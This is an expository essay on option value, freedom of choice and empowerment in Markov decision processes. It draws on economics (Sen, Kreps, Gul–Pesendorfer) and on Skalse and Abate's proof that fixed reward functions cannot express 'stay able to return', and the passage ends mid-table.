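# Option value and empowerment as objectives in sequential decision models

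## Markov decision processes and what it means to have options

Option value is the extra value a position has because choices remain open in it. People who pay more for a refundable ticket are buying option value, and few of them would call the money wasted if they ended up taking the trip. Empowerment, a related idea from the study of artificial agents, is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it next. Economists have worked on option value since the 1960s, and computer scientists have worked on empowerment since the 2000s. Researchers hope to turn advice such as "keep your options open" or "leave other people able to get what they want" into an objective that someone could compute and an agent could pursue.

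Most attempts by computer scientists to define what it means to have options start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The MDP came out of operations research in the 1950s and is also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from rewards how to behave.

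### The model

At each step of an MDP, the world is in some state, the agent takes one of the actions available to it, and the world moves to a next state, which may be the same one. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a door locks behind the first person to use it, the state must include whether someone has used it.

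A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call everything in the MDP except the reward function the environment. This split is useful for thinking about options because what an agent could reach depends on the environment alone, while the reward function determines only which of those things are worth reaching.

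A policy is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when rewards never stop. A reward of $r$ at every step adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10r$ here.

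The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. The optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition function. The value of a state is the most that any available action can bring, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, averaged over possible next states. The equation reduces a problem about the whole future to a problem about one step, provided the values of the next states are already known. In small problems, one can start at the end and work back.

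The Bellman optimality equation calculates the value of an action by averaging over all its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state is the maximum over the available actions, so actions worse than the best one don't affect it.

### Three rooms

A small example shows how that maximum affects options. From a start state, an agent enters room A, B or C. Inside the room it takes one of three actions, each leading to one of three outcomes, $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$. The outcomes are absorbing, meaning that an agent that reaches one never leaves it.

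| Room | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| B | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| C | $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$, each with probability 1/3 | the same | the same |

The agent has three actions in every room, so counting actions cannot distinguish the rooms. Rooms B and C both have three possible outcomes, but the agent can choose its outcome only in B.

Now add rewards that the agent knows and that never change. Say it earns 6 at every step it spends in $x_1$, 3 in $x_2$, and nothing in $x_3$, in the rooms or at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the outcomes are worth 60, 30 and 0. One step back, the Bellman equation gives

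$$V^*(A) = 0.9 \times 60 = 54$$
$$V^*(B) = 0.9 \times \max(60, 30, 0) = 54$$
$$V^*(C) = 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}(60 + 30 + 0) = 27$$

and the start state, one step further back again, is worth $0.9 \times 54 = 48.6$.

So A and B are worth the same. B would still be worth 54 if its exits to $x_2$ and $x_3$ were closed. Swapping the rewards of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would lower A to 27 and leave B at 54, but B's lead would come entirely from its exit to $x_2$, since a room with only that exit would also be worth 54. For any fixed and known rewards, B is worth the discounted value of its best outcome, and the two options the agent doesn't use add nothing.

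Economists will recognise the result. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes how, in standard consumer theory, a budget set (all the bundles of goods a consumer could afford) is only as good as the bundle the consumer picks. If every other bundle disappeared, the consumer would count as just as well off as before. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, makes the same point with Jill, a graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. By the usual method, a world where engineering is the only job open to her is as good as one with many desirable careers.

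This conclusion depends on the rewards being fixed and known. If Jill is undecided, or if the agent will learn more about its rewards after it enters the room and before it acts, the spare options can have value even on the standard view. The economist David Kreps analysed this case in 1979.

### Options taken and options available

An option here is an outcome or course of action that is available to an agent, whether or not the agent takes it. (Reinforcement learning also uses the word differently, for an action that lasts several steps.) An agent that reaches $x_1$ through B passes up two other options, while an agent that reaches it through A has no others to pass up.

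The difference lies in what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, so the outcomes alone do not show it. If an agent in B picks among its three actions at random, over many runs it will land in each outcome about a third of the time, just as it would in C, and someone who saw only where it ended up could not tell which room it had used. The difference is a fact about the transition function, and it holds whatever the agent goes on to do. Skalse and Abate borrow a distinction from philosophy between categorical facts, about what actually happens, and modal facts, about what could or could not happen. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. An agent can obey it without ever going back, which is why ordinary reward functions have trouble expressing it.

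Sen gives an example in which an untaken option changes the nature of the one taken. Someone who fasts and someone who starves for lack of food both go without eating, but only the person who could have eaten is fasting. Sen therefore proposes to include the set of options in the description of the choice, writing $x/S$ for "$x$, chosen from $S$". In this notation, arriving at $x_1$ through A is $x_1/\{x_1\}$ and arriving through B is $x_1/\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$, so nobody has to value the two equally.

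The notation undermines one of the most common tests of rational choice, which economists call Property α. If someone picks $x$ from a set, and other items then disappear while $x$ remains, the person should still pick $x$. An agent that maximises fixed rewards in room B always passes if there are no ties, because the largest of three numbers is also the largest of any two that include it. People may have good reasons to fail. Sen imagines preferring *The Times* to every other newspaper until the government forbids the others, and then wanting to read something else. Sen would object to the shrinking of the set, and a reward that depends only on which paper one reads cannot represent that objection.

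### Options as means and as ends

People may value options they will not use either as a means or as an end. On the first view, having more options usually improves the chance of getting something good, and an option that makes no difference to what one gets is worth nothing. On the second, having a choice is good in itself. Sen finds both views among defenders of economic freedom. Milton Friedman praised it mostly for what it produces, while James Buchanan argued for giving liberties priority on grounds that did not depend on their results.

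The three rooms show why options are valuable as means. The rewards 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. In two of them $x_1$ gets the 6 and B ties with A; in the other four B is better. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes a more general argument of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries. If some reward function makes the action with fewer continuations strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of certain states gives another reward function under which the action with more continuations is better. Keeping options open is therefore optimal for most reward functions. The agent doesn't have to value options in themselves. If it knows its own rewards, it heads for the outcome it wants, and actions with more continuations lead to more of the possible outcomes.

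Whether options are also ends is more contested. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that they are not. If freedom of choice had value of its own, Gustafsson says, that value should meet five conditions:

- Where a rational person could prefer either of two options, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one of them.
- Adding options does not improve freedom of choice if every rational person would prefer something already on offer. (Sen's example is a second car much like the first, except that it has a defective gearbox.)
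- Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
- Where there is only one option there is no choice, so no single-option set offers better freedom of choice than another.
- "At least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive: if it holds between a first set and a second, and between the second and a third, it holds between the first and the third.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they are inconsistent. Suppose the options are to buy insurance, to skip it, or to get it free. Any rational person prefers free insurance to the other two, so by the second and third conditions {free} is exactly as good as {buy, skip, free} in freedom of choice. The set {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, by the third condition. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because rational people differ about whether insurance is worth its price. By transitivity, {free} is better than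 {buy}. But each of these sets contains only one option, so under the fourth condition neither can be better.

Gustafsson restores consistency by dropping the first condition, and with it the idea that freedom of choice is valuable in itself. The proof does not require this, since dropping any one of the five conditions would work. Simply counting options violates only the second condition, but it implies that the car with the defective gearbox adds as much freedom as a good one. Gustafsson finds that implausible, and for the value of freedom it probably is. The implication is harder to avoid for a measure whose author does not know what anyone prefers, because without preferences the author cannot tell which car is worse.

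That ignorance also gives a designer a reason to care about options without settling the philosophical question. Imagine a machine that opens one of the three rooms for a person, who then goes in and chooses. If the person knows that $x_1$ is best, A and B are equally good for that person. But if the machine has no information about which outcome the person wants, B is the safer room to open, even though its options are still only means to the person's ends.

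### Three choices for any measure

Measuring how many options an agent has requires deciding what counts as an option. Sen asks "Choice of what?" and warns that the obvious answers can mislead. For example, two people may own identical bicycles but differ greatly in their ability to get about if one of them is disabled. In the rooms example, one could count actions, outcomes that might occur, or outcomes that the agent can bring about at will, and only the last puts B ahead of both A and C. Proposals for artificial agents also differ in what they count. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, count the differences an organism can make in its surroundings and then detect with its own senses, so a difference it cannot sense is not an option. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals, where a goal is a set of states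 that a person would accept as success, so "end in $x_1$ or $x_2$" can be a goal as well as "end in $x_1$".

The next decision is whose options to count. Klyubin and colleagues count the organism's own. Heitzig and Potham object that earlier proposals for keeping machines cautious measure lost options from the machine's perspective, and they instead measure the capabilities of every human in the model. In the version with the door-opening machine, the machine has nothing left to do once a door is open, while the person inside B can still choose among three outcomes. The decision is harder with two people, because the door one of them needs may shut the other in.

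The options also have to be added up. Foster sorts the economists' methods by how much they assume about preferences. With no information about preferences, one can count the items on a menu, which is the set of alternatives from which someone will later choose. With one known preference, one can take the value of the best item, which again ties A and B. With several possible preferences, one can rank a menu above another only when all of them agree, but this leaves many pairs unranked. One can also rank every pair by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the menu's best item under each one.

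Options are harder to count when outcomes depend on chance. In C the agent has a one-in-three chance of $x_2$ whatever it does, and it is unclear whether that counts as a third of an option or as none. Heitzig and Potham hold that a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses, and they add up goals in a way that reflects this preference for reliability. They then have to add up power across people, giving more weight to those with little of it, and across time, deciding how much a later gain in power can offset a loss now.

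## Choosing between menus: Kreps's preference for flexibility

Someone who books a restaurant for next week may not know whether they will want salad or steak. They would then prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only salad, and to one that serves only steak. A diner with a fixed, known ranking of dishes could not have both preferences. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) asked what an economist can infer about people who want both dishes available from their ranking of menus alone.

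### Two axioms and a formula

The model has two stages. A person picks a menu now and picks one item from it later. Kreps assumes that the person can rank all menus without cycles, and adds two axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- *Ordinal submodularity*: if adding the items of $y$ to a menu $x$ makes no difference, then adding them to a larger menu that contains $x$ makes no difference either. In symbols, if $x \sim x \cup y$, then $x \cup z \sim x \cup y \cup z$ for every $z$.

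Monotonicity excludes people who would rather have fewer options. Ordinal submodularity excludes cases where one item makes another more attractive. For example, a diner who likes to order the middle size violates ordinal submodularity. If the menu has only a small portion, adding a large one makes no difference, because the diner still orders the small. But if the menu has a small and a medium, adding a large makes the medium the middle size, and the diner is happier.

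Kreps proved that, with finitely many items, a ranking satisfies both axioms exactly when someone could produce it by scoring menus with a formula of this form:

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, and $U(b,s)$ is the utility of item $b$ under that taste. A menu's score is the utility of its best item under each taste, summed over all tastes. For example, suppose salad is worth 2 and steak 0 under one taste, and salad is worth 0 and steak 1 under another. The salad restaurant then scores 2, the steak restaurant 1, and the restaurant with both dishes 3. The formula has no separate term for probabilities because $U$ already includes them. Doubling a taste's probability doubles its utilities.

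### Inferring the tastes

We observe only the rankings of menus, not the tastes in this formula. The theorem guarantees that some set of tastes would explain the rankings.

One can build such a set from closed menus, which are menus that any new item would improve. Adding to a menu every item that doesn't improve it produces a closed menu, because by ordinal submodularity adding all of these items together doesn't improve it either. Each closed menu gets its own taste, under which everything in the menu is worth 0 and everything outside it is worth 1. Adding an item to a menu then raises the menu's value under at least one of these tastes exactly when the item improves the menu. The remaining step is to weight the tastes so that two menus are also ranked correctly when neither contains the other.

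The closed menus also show whether a person is uncertain about their preferences. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, compare Alice, who knows that she prefers $x$ to $y$ to $z$, with Bob, who may turn out to prefer $y$ to $x$. Alice's closed menus are $\{z\}$, $\{y,z\}$ and $\{x,y,z\}$, each contained in the next. Bob has the same three and also $\{x,z\}$, because adding $y$ to that menu would help him. His closed menus are therefore not all nested, since neither $\{x,z\}$ nor $\{y,z\}$ contains the other.

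Unfortunately, many different sets of tastes can explain the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who always prefers the menu with more items. This ranking satisfies both of Kreps's axioms, and either half of the following table explains it:

| Item | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ |
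|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $b_3$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three items score 4, 5 and 6 with the $s$ tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the $t$ tastes. Both sets of tastes rank the menus in the same order, even though a person with the $s$ tastes is always indifferent between two of the items and a person with the $t$ tastes never is.

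Dekel and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers $b_1$ or a coin toss between $b_2$ and $b_3$, and we add a coin toss between $b_1$ and $b_2$. With the $s$ tastes the score stays at 5, because the new lottery is never better than both of the others. With the $t$ tastes the score rises from 4.5 to 5, because someone with taste $t_2$ would choose the new lottery. We can therefore tell which set of tastes is correct by whether the person values the extra lottery. More generally, Dekel and colleagues prove that if later tastes obey expected utility theory, under which a lottery is worth the average utility of its prizes, then the ranking of menus determines the set of tastes essentially uniquely. If Bob values every addition to a menu that Alice values, his set of tastes contains all of hers.

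Another way to get uniqueness is to allow only all-or-nothing tastes like the ones constructed above. Dekel and colleagues attribute this approach to Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999). An all-or-nothing taste is a set of acceptable items, much like the goals that Heitzig and Potham count to measure human power.

Even with lotteries, choices between menus do not reveal how likely each taste is. Someone may want salad available because they will probably prefer it slightly, or because there is a small chance that they will hate steak. Doubling the utilities under a taste and halving its probability leaves every menu's score unchanged. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, solve this by also observing what people later pick from the menu. If the diner orders salad on three nights in ten, the taste for salad has probability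 0.3. Later choices can also show that the diner mispredicted their own tastes, for instance if they insisted on a restaurant with both dishes but order steak every time.

### The rooms with unknown payoffs

In the three rooms, the agent knew its rewards from the start, and the options it didn't use were worth nothing. Suppose instead that each outcome gives a single reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the agent doesn't know the rewards when it picks a room. Discounting doesn't matter here, so we omit it.

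If the agent learns the payoffs inside the room, before it acts, then in room B it takes the best of three. The chance that all three payoffs are below $t$ is $t^3$, so the best one averages

$$\int_0^1 (1 - t^3)\,dt = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Room A leads to $x_1$ whatever the agent learns, and $x_1$ pays 1/2 on average. In room C, the agent knows the payoffs but can't choose among the outcomes, so it also gets 1/2 on average. Room C is in effect a menu with a single lottery, which the agent can pick in three ways, rather than a menu of three outcomes.

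If the agent doesn't learn the payoffs before it acts, it can do no better in B than to pick an outcome blindly, and all three rooms are worth 1/2:

| When the agent learns the payoffs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the room, before acting | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| After acting, or never | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The extra 1/4 in room B is option value. An agent with an even chance of learning the payoffs before choosing gets half of that in expectation, so B is worth 5/8 to it.

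Each added option brings a smaller gain than the one before. The best of $n$ independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$ averages $n/(n+1)$, so a second option adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12 and a fourth adds 1/20.

An agent that already knows the payoffs when it picks a room gets no option value from B, but B's value still averages 3/4 over many draws of the payoffs. An outsider who doesn't know the agent's rewards would therefore value B at 3/4. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure likewise averages over reward functions.

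### Irreversible decisions

Before Kreps, economists had found this kind of value in irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. A planner who leaves a valley wild can still build there later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the planner expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it wild has a benefit beyond its average payoff, because the planner can act on the new information. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value, and even a planner who cares only about average payoffs should count it.

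Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future payoffs with their averages will take the irreversible action too often. For example, entering room A commits the agent to $x_1$. Suppose A offers a bonus of 0.1. A planner who uses averages compares 0.6 for A with 0.5 for B and enters A. But if the agent will learn the payoffs before it acts, B is worth 0.75, so entering A is a mistake, as it would be for any bonus below 0.25. The quasi-option value of B is its value to a planner who expects to learn minus its value to one who ignores learning, which here is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

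Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied uncertainty about the world, while Kreps studied uncertainty about tastes. The arithmetic is the same, and the main difference is in the evidence. An outsider can often check what a valley turned out to be worth but has to infer a diner's tastes from the diner's choices.

### Menus that lead to further menus

Kreps's model ends after one choice from a menu. A saver's problem goes on for longer, because spending more this year means choosing from a smaller set of purchases next year. Krishna and Sadowski (2014), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the theory to such problems. Each item on a menu now provides some consumption $c$ and a next menu $y$. The person's tastes depend partly on an observable state of the world, $s$, which changes over time according to a Markov process. Leaving out the lotteries, the value of a menu has roughly this form:

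$$V(x,s) = \mathbb{E}_{u \mid s}\Big[\max_{(c,y) \in x} \big\{ u(c) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(y,s') \mid s] \big\}\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the taste the person turns out to have, and $s'$ is the next state of the world. This is a Bellman equation like the one for an MDP, except that the person learns their taste before taking the maximum and averages over tastes when looking ahead.

An MDP can contain this model if, at the moment of choice, its state includes the menu, the state of the world and the present taste, $(x,s,u)$. The reward for choosing $(c,y)$ is then $u(c)$, an ordinary reward function. In the rooms example, "in B" becomes a family of states, one for each possible set of payoffs, and the transition function draws one when the agent enters. The usual Bellman equation then gives entering B a value of 3/4. If the states are only the rooms, each outcome must have one fixed reward. The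 best a modeller can do is use the average, 1/2, and the option value disappears. It also disappears if the state includes the payoffs but the agent can't see them.

So option value doesn't always require a new kind of objective. A designer can use an ordinary reward function if they know the possible tastes, how likely each one is, and when the agent will learn them, but often they don't know these things.

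If tastes persist, the agent's present taste affects what it should expect later. Suppose the agent in the rooms example knows its payoffs today but will collect only tomorrow. With probability $\rho$ the payoffs stay the same, and otherwise the agent gets a new draw. Let $m$ be today's best payoff. Committing to that outcome now is worth $\rho m + (1-\rho)/2$. Waiting in B and choosing tomorrow is worth $\rho m + (1-\rho) \times 3/4$. The benefit of waiting is therefore $(1-\rho)/4$, which is a quarter when tastes are new each day and zero when they never change. *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2021) studies how the persistence of tastes relates to the desire to delay commitment in a general model.

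Persistence also makes it risky to leave tastes out of the state. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) gives voting as an example. People who voted Republican in 2016 were probably more likely to do so in 2020 than people who voted Democrat, even if both groups faced the same candidates. An observer who records only the menus will find that earlier choices help predict later ones, so the menus alone do not have the Markov property.

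The state may also have to include what the agent is able to learn. *Subjective Information Choice Processes* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models people whose choice of what information to gather affects what they can learn next time. For example, someone who studied the options yesterday may be too tired to study them today. In the paper's equation, a menu's value depends on the menu itself, the state of the world and a third variable that tracks the person's capacity to learn. An agent that arrives in room B too tired to inspect the payoffs gets no option value from the three options there.

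A modeller can also get the sign of option value wrong by adding random shocks to the wrong part of the model. Frick and colleagues consider an agent that can consume $a$ now, or wait and then choose between $a$ and $b$. If the shocks affect only how much the agent enjoys $a$ and $b$, the value of waiting is the discounted expected value of whichever item turns out better. But many statistical models of repeated choice add a separate shock to waiting itself, unrelated to what the agent could choose later. Frick and colleagues show that an agent in these models usually decides as early as it can, even when delay itself does not reduce its payoff and could bring useful information.

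### Counting options

So far, options have mattered only because they might be used. Ahn and Sarver state this as an axiom: if adding an item makes a menu better for a person, that person must sometimes choose the item. People who value choice for its own sake may violate the axiom, because they may be glad to have an option they know they will never use.

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published the best-known axioms for valuing freedom of choice in this way in 1990:

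- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A menu of two different items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of items. Since $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ tie, adding $x_3$ to both shows that $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$ also tie. Swapping items one at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie. Similarly, $\{x_1,x_2\}$ beats $\{x_1\}$, so adding $x_3$ to both shows that three items beat two, and so on.

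Pattanaik and Xu saw a problem with their third axiom. If one traveller can go only by train and another only by blue car, they have equal freedom. The axiom implies that they still have equal freedom when each is also offered a red car, even though the first can now choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the car's colour. Counting options also gives full weight to bad ones, such as Sen's car with the defective gearbox.

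The outcomes from the rooms example show how far the two approaches can differ. For the middle column below, we again assume that the agent learns the payoffs before it chooses.

| Menu | Average best payoff | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 2/3 | 2 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, and an exact copy of $x_2$ | 2/3 | 3 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, and an outcome that always pays 0 | 2/3 | 3 |

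In the first three rows, both measures rank the menus in the same order because, when payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, the best item on a longer menu is better on average. An agent that values flexibility only as a means to a higher payoff will therefore also prefer the longer menu. The rankings differ in the last two rows, where two options are known to be copies or one is known to be worthless.

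Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, defend counting from a similar starting point. If we know only that a menu is better than any smaller menu inside it, many pairs remain unranked, such as $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. They look for the complete ranking closest to this incomplete one. For every collection of menus from which someone might have to choose, they compare the menus that each ranking would leave as acceptable choices, and they add up the differences. Ranking menus by the number of items gives the smallest total. Their distance measure weights every difference equally, which they consider natural when there is no prior reason to distinguish the alternatives, but knowing that the red and blue cars are near-substitutes is such a reason.

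Something close to counting also appears in applied economics, without anyone having argued that choice is good in itself. In the discounted logit model, a standard tool for estimating dynamic decisions, each action receives its own independent random shock. A menu of $n$ actions that are equally good apart from the shocks is worth $\log n$ more than a menu with only one of them, even if the actions are practically the same. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, add a penalty for the size of the menu:

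$$V(A) = \log \sum_{a \in A} e^{U(a)} - \kappa \log |A|$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$ before its shock, $|A|$ is the number of actions on the menu, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 0$, a menu of three equally good actions is worth $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ more than a menu with only one of them. With $\kappa = 1$, the two menus are worth the same, and the agent would like to remove any action worse than average. Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that such an agent might fear choosing a bad action by accident or find it an effort to consider more options.

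### When a smaller menu is better

People on a diet may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, even if they would order the salad anyway. This violates monotonicity, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a theory of it in 2001. They replaced monotonicity with an axiom called set betweenness: if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then the union of the two menus is no better than $x$ and no worse than $y$. With this axiom and a few standard ones, the value of a menu is

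$$V(x) = \max_{b \in x}\,[u(b) + v(b)] - \max_{b \in x} v(b)$$

Here $u$ measures how good an item is in the diner's considered judgement and $v$ measures how tempting it is. Suppose the salad has $u = 5$ and $v = 0$, and the burger has $u = 2$ and $v = 2$. The salad alone is worth 5 and the burger alone is worth 2. With both on the menu, the diner chooses the salad, since 5 is more than $2 + 2$, but the menu is worth only $5 - 2 = 3$ because resisting the burger lowers its value by 2. If the burger's temptation rises to 4, the diner chooses the burger, and the menu with both dishes is worth 2, the same as the burger alone.

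Dekel and colleagues can represent these preferences too, by giving some tastes a negative weight. In their framework, temptation is a future taste that the person would rather not satisfy. Their theory allows many such tastes, while set betweenness effectively allows only one. In their example, someone could resist either a sweet snack or a salty snack but worries about both. Adding the sweet or the salty snack to a menu with only a healthy one makes the menu worse, and a menu with all three may be worse than either pair. Set betweenness rules out that last judgement, though it seems reasonable.

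An unused option can also do harm by making a choice look bad afterwards. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a doctor who must answer for not choosing the treatment that turned out best. This doctor values a menu at the average payoff of the treatments the doctor would choose, minus $K$ times the average gap between that payoff and the payoff of the treatment that turned out best. In their example, adding an experimental treatment to two established ones raises the average payoff from 6 to 6.5 but widens the gap from 2 to 3.5. A doctor with $K$ above 1/3 prefers not to have the experimental treatment available. Having it would not worsen the doctor's decisions, since the doctor would still pick the best treatment given the evidence at the time.

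In the rooms example, this reverses the ranking of A and B if the agent learns the payoffs only after it acts. It then gets 1/2 on average in either room. In B, the best option in hindsight is worth 3/4 on average, so the room's value falls to $1/2 - K/4$. In A there is no other option, so the value stays at 1/2.

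## Why a fixed reward function cannot say "stay able to return"

The economists' formulas in the previous section score a menu directly. An ordinary reward function assigns numbers only to the states an agent visits and the actions it takes there, so it has trouble expressing objectives about unused options, such as Skalse and Abate's instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its start state. If the designer rewards each visit to the start state, the agent will keep going back, although it only had to be able to. The designer could instead penalise the agent for entering dead ends, but that requires knowing which states are dead ends, and a state with no way out in one building may have one in another.

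### Rewards that depend on what is possible

The instruction is modal, meaning that it concerns what could happen, so whether an agent obeys it depends on the transition function $T$ as well as on the agent's path. A modal reward function therefore takes $T$ as an extra input. It is written $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,T)$, where $\Diamond$ is the logical symbol for "possibly", and gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the transition function is $T$. For example, the reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot get back to the start. This rule is the same in every environment, but the states it penalises depend on $T$. Fixing $T$ leaves an ordinary reward function, $R^{\Diamond}_T(s,a)$.

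Could an ordinary reward function $R$ do the same job? Skalse and Abate answer this by comparing how the two rank policies. In any given environment, a reward function ranks all policies by their expected return. They define three terms:

- $R$ and $R^{\Diamond}$ are *contingently equivalent* given $T$ if they rank all policies the same way in the environment with transition function $T$.
- $R$ and $R^{\Diamond}$ are *robustly equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way for every $T$.
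- $R^{\Diamond}$ is *vacuous* if some single ordinary reward function ranks policies the same way as $R^{\Diamond}$ for every $T$.

A vacuous modal reward function can still depend on $T$ in a superficial way. Suppose a designer doubles all rewards in any environment where some action has a random result. The rewards then depend on $T$, but doubling them all never changes how policies rank, so the designer could have left them alone.

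### The theorem

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that for any modal reward function and any transition function $T$, some ordinary reward function is contingently equivalent to the modal one given $T$. The theorem also establishes that no ordinary reward function is robustly equivalent to a modal reward function unless the modal one is vacuous.

To prove the first part, take $R^{\Diamond}_T$ itself. Someone who knows $T$ can compute the modal reward for each state and action and list the results in an ordinary reward table. For the second part, suppose some $R$ were robustly equivalent to $R^{\Diamond}$. Then $R$ would rank policies as $R^{\Diamond}$ does for every $T$, so $R^{\Diamond}$ would be vacuous by definition.

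The second part follows immediately from the definition, as Skalse and Abate point out. But we would learn nothing from it about the instruction to stay able to return if that instruction were vacuous. We therefore need to show that tasks of this kind are not vacuous, and we can do so with the three rooms.

### Swapping the rooms

Leave out room C, and consider two possible layouts for the other rooms:

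| Room | Original layout | Swapped layout |
|---|---|---|
| A | every action leads to $x_1$ | actions 1, 2 and 3 lead to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
| B | actions 1, 2 and 3 lead to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | every action leads to $x_1$ |

The task is to enter a room from which the agent can reach $x_2$. The modal reward is 1 for entering such a room and 0 for everything else, so the outcome the agent then takes doesn't affect the reward. In the original layout the agent should enter B, and in the swapped layout it should enter A.

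One policy enters A and takes action 1, and another enters B and takes action 1. In both layouts, action 1 leads to $x_1$ from either room, so each policy goes through the same states and actions in both. Any ordinary reward function therefore gives each policy the same return in both layouts. If the policy that enters B has the higher return in the original layout, it also has the higher return in the swapped layout, where it should have the lower one. No ordinary reward function can rank the two policies correctly in both layouts, so the task is not vacuous.

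In Sen's notation, taking action 1 in B is $x_1/\{x_1,x_2,x_3\}$ in the original layout and $x_1/\{x_1\}$ in the swapped one. The reward function is the same in both cases because it depends on $x_1$ and not on the set.

We can prove that a fixed reward function cannot express "stay able to return". Suppose an agent can walk into either of two offices and sit down. In building A the door of the first office locks behind it, and in building B the door of the second office does. Whichever office it picks, an agent that never tries the door has the same history in both buildings, so it gets the same reward in both. The reward function therefore cannot favour the second office in A and the first in B, as "stay able to return" requires.

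Rewarding $x_2$ itself does not solve this. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in $x_2$ and 0 elsewhere. It will correctly enter B in the original layout and A in the swapped one, but it will then go on to take $x_2$, which was not part of the task. A policy that enters the right room and takes $x_1$ earns 0, the same as a policy that enters the wrong room.

The task's indifference between outcomes rules out this reward and many others. Let $p$ and $q$ be the rewards for entering A and B, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the rewards for action $i$ inside A and B, and let $X_i$ be the discounted value of staying in $x_i$ forever. The returns are:

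| Policy | Original layout | Swapped layout |
|---|---|---|
| Enter A, take action $i$ | $p + \gamma a_i + \gamma^2 X_1$ | $p + \gamma a_i + \gamma^2 X_i$ |
| Enter B, take action $i$ | $q + \gamma b_i + \gamma^2 X_i$ | $q + \gamma b_i + \gamma^2 X_1$ |

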